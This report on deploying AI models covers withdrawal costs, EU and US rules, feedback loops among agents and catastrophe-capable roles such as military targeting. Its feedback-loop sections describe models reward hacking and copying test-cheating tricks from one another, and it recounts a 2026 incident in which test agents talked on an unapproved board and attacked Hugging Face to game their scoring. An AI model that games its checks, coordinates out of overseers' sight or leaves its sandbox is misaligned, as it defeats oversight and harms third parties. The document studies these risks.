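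Having more trained staff also justifies withdrawing a model at a lower probability of a fault. In the earlier example, twenty working days without the agent cost £9,600 with three trained clerks and £4,800 with six. If a suspected fault could cost the office £200,000, the probability above which withdrawal is worthwhile falls from 4.8% to 2.4%. There seems to be no study of how often staff need to practise to replace an agent, or of whether organisations that hold drills withdraw unsafe models sooner. Drills can also cause harm, since a hospital that turns off a useful model may treat patients more slowly that day.

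Portable data and tests make it easier to switch models. The office can keep its supplier notes in plain text and store a test set of old invoices with known correct answers outside the provider's system. This takes some storage and upkeep, and may mean giving up convenient features that work with only one model. A replacement would still need new approvals, which made up much of the expected delay at the Pentagon.

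Somebody also needs the authority to stop the model without calling a meeting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has an internal advisory group recommend safeguards for deployment. OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. This procedure is reasonable for a release decision that takes weeks, but an alert at night needs one named person on duty. In the accounts office, an hour's stop costs £90, so ten one-hour false alarms a year would cost only £900. At a large payment company, each could cost millions, and the person on duty will hesitate if managers punish false alarms. The September incident shows that unclear authority can delay a stop, but one case is not enough to estimate how much time a named person would save.

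Limiting what one model may control reduces the damage it can do. The office might let its agent pay only bills under £500, or divide the invoices between two models. The first limit takes up clerks' time, and the second requires another contract and another set of tests. If a limit halves both the cost of stopping (C) and the possible harm (H), the threshold stays the same. Using two models would give much less protection if they shared a fault. Evidence on the right size for such a limit is also missing.

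### Legal duties in 2026

The European Union already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to take some of these steps. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 28 requires firms to have an exit strategy for any digital service that they buy from an outside supplier and that supports a "critical or important" function. They must be able to leave "without disruption to their business activities", and their exit plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically". They must also keep a register of their contracts and consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace.

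DORA's rules can cover a bank's contract for a model if the model supports a critical function. They don't cover the accounts office's contract, because the office isn't part of a financial firm. The rules let a firm plan to move a service to another supplier or back in-house. A bank could therefore meet the duty by arranging for a second model, but it would still be exposed to a fault that both models share.

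The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives customers of cloud and similar data processing services the right to switch providers. Articles 23 to 31 limit the notice period to two months and normally give the provider 30 days to complete the move. If that is not technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months. Providers may charge no more than the direct cost of switching, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all.

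The definition of a data processing service is broad and probably covers many model APIs. Customers can take the data their use generated, but not material protected as the provider's trade secret or intellectual property. The accounts office could recover its notes and logs, which make up £2,000 of its £14,000 switching cost. The law would do little to reduce the £5,000 for rewriting and testing instructions or the £3,000 for new approvals.

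The EU's AI Act imposes more direct duties to keep people in control, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt such a system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

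These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For now, most deployers have no duty under the Act to provide a stop button. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has had the power under Article 93 to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This gives a public body a say, so the decision need not depend only on the provider's own losses, but it does not reduce what deployers lose when a model is withdrawn.

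The United States has no equivalent power in force. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers of powerful systems to be able to shut them down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. It was still with a House committee in early September.

Financial authorities also watch for many firms relying on the same supplier. In November 2025, European regulators published their first list of critical technology suppliers under DORA. The 19 companies on it include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In an October 2025 report on monitoring AI, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, proposed tracking how heavily firms rely on particular AI suppliers and how easily they could replace them. It found that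 most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked comparable data.

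## Feedback loops among deployed models

Regulators who track how many firms buy from the same AI supplier can see where a single fault would affect many firms at once. A fault can also start small at one firm and grow because other firms' models react to it, even if every firm has a different supplier. Feedback between the models determines whether the fault grows or dies out.

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes its own later input or use. Suppose an accounts office lets its invoice agent look up past decisions before making a new one. In January the agent wrongly accepts a £100 surcharge. In February it treats that decision as a precedent and accepts £70 of surcharges it would otherwise have refused. In March it follows the February decisions and wrongly accepts another £49. Each pass through the loop multiplies the error by 0.7, a factor called the loop gain.

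If the gain g is between 0 and 1, a disturbance of 1 adds up over all the rounds to:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

At a gain of 0.7, the sum is about 3.3, so the £100 mistake costs the office about £333, nearly all of it within a year. This is a damping loop, in which each round's error is smaller than the last. At a gain of 1, the office would overpay by £100 every month and the total would grow without limit. Above 1, the loop is amplifying. At 1.1, the monthly error would double about every seven months if nobody caught it.

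The gain can also be negative. If clerks respond to each overpayment by making the agent refuse some valid charges the next month, a gain of −0.5 reduces the net error to £67. If each correction were larger than the error before it, with a gain of −1.1 for example, the office would swing between overpaying and underpaying by growing amounts. A disturbance dies out only if the gain is between −1 and 1.

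### Two stable agents that are unstable together

Now suppose the supplier writes its invoices with an agent of its own, which decides what to charge by looking at what it charged before. Left to itself, this agent also repeats 70% of last month's wrong charges. But each agent also reads the other's documents, and 40% of its error passes to the other every month:

Office next month = 0.7 × office + 0.4 × supplier

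Supplier next month = 0.4 × office + 0.7 × supplier

| Month | Office's error | Supplier's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| February | £70 | £40 | £110 |
| March | £65 | £56 | £121 |
| April | £67.90 | £65.20 | £133.10 |

The total error grows by a factor of 1.1 each month, because each pound of error at one firm leaves 70p there and adds 40p at the other. Either firm could have tested its own agent alone, measured a gain of 0.7 and concluded that errors would die out.

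The same test works for any number of systems. The four numbers in the two equations form a matrix, and the disturbance grows in the long run if the matrix's spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is more than 1, as it is here, at 1.1. With ten agents that each return 0.7 to themselves, the group becomes unstable once each agent passes more than about 0.033 to each of the others. Links too weak for two firms to notice could therefore matter when many firms are connected.

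A deployer can see the whole of a loop inside its own deployment and cut it. When a loop runs between two firms, each has only its own records and may not know that the other uses an agent. Real gains also vary from task to task, so nobody could fill in this table for an actual office, but the calculation shows what they would have to measure.

### Agents that react to their own results

The shortest feedback loop involves a single agent responding to the results of its own earlier work. A reward hack scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. Models can learn reward hacks in training, but in 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues described how a model can also pick them up in use, which they called in-context reward hacking. In their example, an agent writes social media posts to raise engagement. It reviews its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which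 increases both engagement and toxicity.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, explains that the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) stay fixed while its outputs adapt to accumulated context and feedback. The invoice agent could drift in the same way if its goal were to settle every invoice within five days. Querying a supplier causes delay, and the log would show that unqueried invoices meet the target, so the agent would query fewer invoices.

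*COBALT* (2026) gave models coding tasks with some faulty tests as feedback, and found considerable in-context reward hacking even in the latest models. The models could change their own code but not the tests. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced some of this behaviour, but the paper calls the remaining problem "non-negligible".

These experiments don't measure the loop gain of an agent in ordinary use. To measure it, a deployer would have to run two copies of the agent on similar work and let only one see its own past results, which few deployers have a reason to do.

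Starting each task with an empty record is an easy way to damp the loop. Limiting the number of steps also helps, because at a gain of 1.1 per round an error grows only 2.6-fold in ten rounds. In the survey that Stein cites, most deployers stopped their agents within ten steps, but step limits offer less protection as agents take on longer jobs. Human review works if the reviewer looks at something other than the target, because a clerk who checks only whether the office paid its invoices on time would see the drift as an improvement.

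The loop changes how an agent uses its existing tools but doesn't give it new ones. A manager might give it new tools or more authority, though. For example, if the agent's payment times keep improving, the manager may raise its £500 limit without knowing that the agent has stopped asking questions.

### Users and the models that learn from them

A slower loop runs through the people who use a model. People pick up views from models, and developers train later models partly on what those people write and which answers they prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that a belief has become dominant and hard to dislodge, not that a deployer can't practically switch models.

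In one formal model, a group of people and one language model all estimate the same unknown number. Each round, every person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and combines it with the language model's latest estimate. The language model then combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. Evidence gets counted twice because people treat the language model's answer as independent, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. The language model likewise treats their estimates as independent, although they partly consist of its own earlier answers. As a result, everyone's confidence grows faster than the evidence.

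Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the model gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the model's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group reaches the truth if:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

The loop gain measures how much influence is amplified over a full circuit from the model to the people and back. When it is above 1, their estimates never converge on the truth. With 100 people, the gain exceeds 1 if the model and the people each give the other's estimates a weight of just over 0.1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each of several settings. At a gain of 0.9 the estimates approached the truth, and at 1.1 they settled on a false value every time.

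That threshold, which seems low, depends on the model giving each person the same weight however many people there are. If the model instead averaged 100 people's views, each person would have a weight of 0.01 and the gain would equal λ₂, which stays below 1 as long as people trust the model less than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as a group gets larger. They also list factors that their equations leave out, such as fact-checking and abilities that models gain from sources other than people.

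Their second test was a text-based simulation. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that summarized their opinions and reported the summary back to them. On all four questions tested, opinions ended up bunched near one end of the scale. Since one small model played every part, this may reflect that model's tendency to agree as much as how people behave.

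The third test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. If the loop exists, users' messages should cover a narrower range of ideas over time, and the narrowing should speed up when a model version trained on newer human data replaces the old one.

The evidence for the first prediction was mixed. In messages about morality, politics and religion, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The second prediction had stronger support. On the study's main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three version changes. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six of their measures suggested a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant.

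A sudden shift on the day a new version is released is better evidence of a feedback loop than a slow trend, because most other influences on users change gradually. But a new version also writes differently and has different strengths, so people may start asking it about other subjects for reasons unrelated to the loop. The study doesn't trace any opinion from users into a model and back to users. It reports that the cause of the drops is not yet certain and calls for randomised trials, which AI companies could run most easily. A narrower range of ideas also doesn't show that users hold false beliefs. The loop may well exist, but nobody has measured its gain outside a laboratory.

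Model collapse is a related loop that can occur without users changing their minds. A model trained on text from earlier models loses quality and variety, and passes the loss on when the next model trains on its text. Including new human writing in the training data weakens this loop. As a rough illustration, if 70% of a new model's training text came from its predecessor, and the new model copied errors in proportion, it would inherit 70% of its predecessor's errors, a gain of 0.7. The gain would be higher if the people who wrote the other 30% had picked up some of the same errors from the older model.

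New model versions usually arrive months apart, so people have time to notice an error and bring in outside evidence. Rival models add some variety, though less if they are all trained on the same websites. The loop mainly changes what models write and what people think. It would increase a model's authority only indirectly, if people came to trust the model with more decisions after repeatedly hearing their own views from it.

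### Models that choose other models' work

A model gains or loses work more directly when another model makes the choice. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), models saw two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and had to recommend one. The final version, published in 2025, covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models wrote the model-written descriptions and made the recommendations.

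In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reconstructed the results from the study's counts. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

The gap is large, but it doesn't always show bias. In the 2024 version of the study, human judges also preferred GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers, 60% of the time, so the models may have chosen those summaries because they were better written. The judges were research assistants and the sample was small. Some models also strongly favoured one position. In one set of comparisons a model picked the first description 92% of the time, and in another a different model picked the second 89% of the time. The study presented every pair in both orders, which keeps position from favouring either side but pulls the results towards 50%. The models'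 real preference could therefore be stronger than the results suggest.

Żatuchin found no clear sign that models prefer product advertisements they wrote themselves. The models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the quality of the text and their general tastes would predict (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.4 points, so it can't rule out a small one. In a hiring study described by the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026), however, models that screened résumés tended to prefer those written by the same model. Both results could be right, since résumés and product advertisements are different kinds of text.

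If each model favours its own text, having many models in the market spreads the advantage among them and dampens the feedback loop. But if all models favour the same kind of text, an employer gains little by screening applications with a different model from the one most applicants used.

Models' preference for model-written text becomes a feedback loop only when it changes what people submit. A supplier whose human-written offers keep losing has a reason to let a model write the next one, and a buyer who receives many more polished offers has a reason to let a model read them. Laurito and colleagues warn that the cost of access to a model could become a "tax" on taking part in the market. But their experiments measure only which offers models choose. Nobody can calculate the strength of the loop without knowing how many suppliers change their methods after losing.

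Models may also steer people towards AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models featured AI options prominently in their recommendations and overestimated salaries for AI jobs. The paper suggests that this preference could reinforce itself as model-written text enters later training data, but doesn't test this.

Coding agents often choose between suppliers, because most programs rely on outside services for things like storage, translation or signing in. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 30 kinds of application and found that they heavily favoured Google and Amazon. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of the speech recognition programs it wrote. Models sometimes replaced a service the user had already chosen. The study began after one of the researchers asked a Gemini model to fix a program built on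 a free tool, and it returned one that used a paid Google service.

Google's popularity probably explains much of this, since DeepSeek has no stake in Google. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate popularity from favouritism by comparing ten models whose providers sell such services, or have close ties to a company that does, with three models without such ties. Across 20 kinds of task, six of the ten chose the affiliated services significantly more often than the three unaffiliated models did. The largest difference was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

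The bias was stronger when the models worked as agents and built a ten-file program. Gemini 2.5 Flash's difference rose to 39.2 points. When it chose Google for the first file, it also chose Google about 90% of the time in four later files that did not need the same provider. Part of this came from planning, because the agent knew all ten tasks from the start. In a separate test, revealing the tasks one at a time cut the figure from 94.6% to 75.5%.

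If the accounts office asked such an agent to build a website for its suppliers, the office could have several more connections to rebuild before leaving that provider. Later models might also learn from the code, adding to the increasing returns that can lock in a market, though this last step is a guess. Catal and colleagues examined code rather than companies, and say that only field studies can show whether the bias leads to real lock-in.

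A deployer can weaken this loop by naming the service it wants and checking that the agent used it. In Catal and colleagues' tests, giving the models a list of alternatives didn't reliably reduce the bias. Unlike the drift of a single agent, this loop can strengthen a provider's position without changing how the model behaves, because each choice brings the provider more work.

### Agents that copy one another

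Agents that share files, plans or messages can influence one another while they run. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they learned to write programs that passed an automatic test without solving the problem. The researchers then gave other models several of these programs, as examples of teammates' work that had passed, and set those models new problems. The table gives the share of the new programs that cheated the test when the examples came from the one of two trained models that spread cheating more.

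| Model given the examples | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

To find out whether the habit would last, Hu and colleagues built chains in which each agent saw only programs that the previous agent had got past the test. They derived a propagation factor, which is the loop gain under another name:

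R = kθ/u

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one example shows cheating, and u is the chance that it solves a problem when none does. Suppose agents see five examples and copy a single bad one 10% of the time. If they can solve 80% of the problems, R is about 0.63 and cheating dies out because honest programs displace the bad ones. If they can solve only 40%, R is 1.25 and cheating spreads.

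The chains broadly followed this pattern. Across all the problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating. On problems that a model could solve at most half the time, cheating often continued long after the original agent was no longer in the chain. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating could increase, and its estimated R was above 1 when the examples contained comments justifying the trick. Those comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain.

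The loop between agents can also combine with an agent's reaction to its own results. GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied the trick on its first attempt. When that attempt failed and it received error reports and more tries, it cheated in 14.5% of cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten. A company that tested only first attempts would have missed most of this cheating.

Cheating also won agents more work. Hu and colleagues had other models assign each task to one of four coding agents, based partly on the agents' records of passing tests. Several of the assigning models chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of it. In those cases, the loop increased the agent's authority as well as spreading its behaviour.

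Review reduced the spread of cheating. Every model tested cheated less when it had to re-examine its own code, and separate reviewing models stopped most of the cheating programs. The reviewers also rejected some honest programs, and most let more cheating through if they knew that a program had passed the test. Of all the work on these loops, this study comes closest to measuring a real gain. But the researchers deliberately trained the first models to cheat and used a test that was easy to fool, so the numbers may not apply to a company's agents.

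Ordinary mistakes can spread in a similar way. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, introduced a single false claim into groups of agents and counted how many repeated it or relied on it. In the early rounds, the claim spreads by this factor each round:

(1 − δ) + βρ

β is the chance that an agent picks up the claim from another agent it reads, δ is the chance that an agent drops it, and ρ is the spectral radius of the network of who reads whom. In a decentralised group, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. If five agents all read one another, ρ is 4 and the factor is about 2.5. The claim ended up with between 82% and 100% of the agents, depending on the shape of the network, and agents almost never dropped it once they had it. A filter that traced claims through the messages prevented this outcome in at least 89% of runs.

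*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses the same threshold, a spectral radius of 1. It also uses the reproduction number from epidemiology to estimate how many new false statements each false statement leads to.

Larger models may be no better than small ones at correcting each other's errors. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached almost total agreement and rarely corrected one another, while small ones stayed more independent. Using different models should help, but the benefit is limited because their errors are correlated.

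Some figures for "error amplification" compare failure rates and don't measure feedback between models. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites a factor of 17.2 for agents that work separately and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. It defines the factor as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, so the factor can be high just because the team has many members, even without a feedback loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured error amplification in 260 set-ups and found no significant link between it and how well the agents performed.

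### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test influenced one another on a large scale, though no one had planned it. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, which had separate tasks and were supposed to be isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

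About 1,200 agents communicated through an unapproved message board. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had received an impossible task by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Each agent's discoveries became input for the others. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group's research into cheating.

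The board also changed which agents directed the work. One agent, which nobody at OpenAI had put in charge, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

The 90% figure is a rate of joining, not a loop gain, which would be the number of further agents each new participant brought in. That number is hard to estimate because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so a simple count of participants would exaggerate how fast the agents recruited one another. Activity fell sharply after many of the runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. By then, the attack had also turned up little about the scoring. A company's agents may run for much longer, so the company couldn't count on runs ending to damp the loop.

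These agents were in a test inside one company and had closely related goals, whereas agents at different firms usually have different tasks and no shared location they can write to. The incident still shows that a feedback loop can form between agents that were meant to be separate, through a connection nobody had identified.

### Comparison with the 2010 flash crash

Researchers who worry about interacting agents often compare them with the trading programs in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, one large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 index. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

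High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sped up. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

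In the crash, as in the invoice example, each program followed a rule that seemed reasonable alone, and the trouble came from how the programs reacted to one another. The regulators could reconstruct the crash afterwards because exchanges keep a record of every trade. No such record covers the messages, files and payments that pass between different companies' agents.

The comparison fails in other ways. Trading programs influenced one another mainly through prices and volumes, while agents can also exchange instructions, tools and access to other systems. Agents' actions can also be harder to undo. A price can recover in minutes, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of that day's most extreme trades, but people can't recall an email and can't always recover a payment. However, models respond far more slowly than trading programs, so people have more time to step in.

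The largest difference is that the contracts traded on one exchange, which could pause trading for everyone for five seconds, while no one can pause the agents of separate companies all at once. Each company can still cut its own link. If the accounts office told its agent to ignore the supplier's past charges, the gain would fall from 1.1 to 0.7 and the errors would die out. But the office would first have to find out that the supplier's agent was also reading the office's payments.

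## Roles in which a model could cause a catastrophe

A catastrophe-capable role is one in which the actions available to a model would be enough to cause a catastrophe if wrongly used, even if such use is very unlikely. The wrong use could come from a mistake, an attacker or misalignment, which means that the model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. When two firms' accounting agents pass an error back and forth, the firms lose money but nobody dies. The same kind of error could do far more harm in a model that selects military targets or runs an electricity grid.

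How many roles qualify depends on what counts as a catastrophe. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A single plane crash can pass California's threshold, so OpenAI's is better for identifying roles that need exceptional care.

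Whether a model's role could cause a catastrophe depends on what the model is connected to, whereas a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a stranger make a nerve agent, is present wherever the model runs. A simple program from the 1970s would have been harmless on an office computer but catastrophic if someone had connected it to missile launchers. A capability can also expand a model's role, because a model that is good at breaking into computers can reach actions that nobody gave it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had no permission to leave their test.

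Most high-stakes work does not meet the definition. A pharmacist's mistake can kill a patient, but it rarely kills more than one, and colleagues usually notice a pattern of mistakes long before the deaths reach the thousands.

### Four tests

Whether a role qualifies depends on how far its actions reach, how fast they take effect, whether people can undo them, and whether someone independent can stop them. Write R for the most lasting harm the role could do if nobody stepped in, r for the lasting harm it could do per hour, and t for the hours between the first wrong action and the moment someone stops it. The harm is then the smaller of two numbers:

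H = min(R, r × t)

The role is catastrophe-capable if H reaches the threshold. R and r include only harm that people cannot undo. The time t depends on who can stop the model, and it may be very long if those people learn what is happening only from the model.

In the accounts office, an agent that pays up to 300 bills a day of at most £500 each can misdirect up to £150,000 a day. If nobody noticed for 60 working days, the company could lose £9 million, which might ruin it but would be far too small a loss to count as a catastrophe.

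| Role | Reach | Speed | Can people undo it? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting military targets | Hundreds of sites a day | Minutes to hours | No | The officer who approves the strike |
| Advising nuclear commanders | Millions of lives | Minutes | No | The leader who receives the advice |
| Controlling a power grid | Tens of millions of people | Seconds | Usually within days, unless equipment is damaged | Protective devices and human operators |
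| Maintaining widely used software | Millions of machines | Minutes to days | Partly, often machine by machine | Other maintainers and users who delay updates |
| Doing AI research in a laboratory | Every later use of the resulting model | Weeks to months | Yes, until the model is released or stolen | The laboratory's staff and any outside assessors |

### Target selection in the Iran war

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software, to a 2017 Pentagon project to sort drone footage. The data company Palantir extended the system to combine radar signals, satellite images and electronic communications, and to recommend what to strike and with which weapons. Claude became part of the system in late 2024. Commanders could then ask, for example, for a list of radar stations ranked by importance, and get a new list within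 minutes of an attack.

Reports differ on how much of the targeting work Claude did. The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) describes Claude and other AI tools as generating targets, ranking them and matching weapons to them. A Wall Street Journal report cited in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) also lists target identification among Claude's uses. But Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven. A model that only summarises can still mislead a commander by leaving something out, but it has less influence than one that ranks the targets.

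The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI had shortened work from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

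Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know exactly how the military had used Claude. He said the company's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the model was used. Retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision in the war's most disputed strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Somebody probably did approve the strike, but it is less clear how much that person could check.

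### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, reports that at least 157 people were killed, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation into what went wrong. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. Builders had apparently finished separating the two by 2017, but US databases still listed the whole compound as military. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

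In early reporting, officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably resulted from human error rather than new technology, and Albergotti's sources agreed. His sources said a fixed site like this would have come from a list that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers had reviewed. They argued that AI might even have prevented the strike, because an internet search would have found the school.

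In September, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said that Maven was given the site along with other candidates and recommended it as a target for the first day of the campaign. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it was unclear why. The pace of the strikes also left less time for confirmation.

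CNN's sources described a different lapse, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*. They said the military's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if some staff ignored these warnings and others relied on a warning that never appeared.

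Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Trump said in March that he believed Iran had hit the school, but has since said that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Iran has accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in its attacks and demanded accountability. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

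Central Command received the investigation's findings in April, an official told CNN, whose report KEYT carried. The Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

The "human error" and "over-reliance" accounts conflict less than they seem. People left the record out of date, and misplaced confidence in software may have made others less likely to catch the error. The public evidence doesn't show that Claude selected the school or even processed its file. Rushed people also make such mistakes without AI. O'Connor compares Minab with the USS *Vincennes*, whose overwhelmed crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

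A language model might not have caught the error either. In November, the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any available in February, marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69–72% of simulated trials, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). How much this matters depends on what clues the simulation gave and how often human analysts would have made the same mistake.

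### When approval is still a check

Target selection has enough reach to cause a catastrophe. If one in a hundred of the 13,000 targets had been an occupied school like the one in Minab, the strikes on those schools would have killed about 20,000 people. Missile strikes are also fast and irreversible. Whether Maven's role could cause a catastrophe therefore depends on the last test, which here is whether the officers who approve its recommendations would stop a bad one.

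Human reviewers have limited time. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had lost about 90% of their staff in recent years, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Working twelve-hour shifts, ten people could have spent about seven minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets, and one person could have spent 43 seconds. Other analysts and lawyers had normally reviewed fixed targets beforehand, so these figures don't include all the review a target received. But no member of the civilian-harm teams looked at the Minab site before the strike.

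More time would not have been enough, because a reviewer who spent an hour rereading the same outdated record would still have approved the strike. The reviewer needed to check another source, such as a recent satellite image or the school's own website. Reviewers must also be able to refuse without risking their careers, which is harder when their commanders want a large attack on the first day.

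An approval log cannot show whether reviewers are doing their job. Suppose 10 of 1,000 strike recommendations are wrong and reviewers never reject a good one. Careful reviewers who catch nine of the errors approve 99.1% of recommendations, and hurried reviewers who catch two approve 99.8%. Either rate could be taken as a sign that the system is reliable, but the hurried reviewers let through eight bad strikes instead of one.

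Planting known errors would distinguish the two groups. Airport security does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans and recording how many the staff find. The military could add a few schools and hospitals, disguised as military targets, to its target lists, remove them before any strike, and count how many the reviewers caught. If they caught few at wartime speed, approval would not count as an independent stop, and the military could slow down or add reviewers until it did.

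Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, argues that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. Such checks would help the military improve later decisions, but they can't replace a check beforehand because they come too late for the people hit by the first strike.

The formal limits leave room for a model that recommends targets to a person. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it covers weapon systems, and it is unclear whether software that recommends targets counts as one. Even the ban on fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic had sought would have allowed a person to approve a target every few seconds.

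### Advice in nuclear command

Control of nuclear weapons is the clearest example of a role in which a model could cause a catastrophe, and it is where governments have set their clearest limits. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use them. There seems to be no public evidence that any country lets a language model launch a nuclear weapon.

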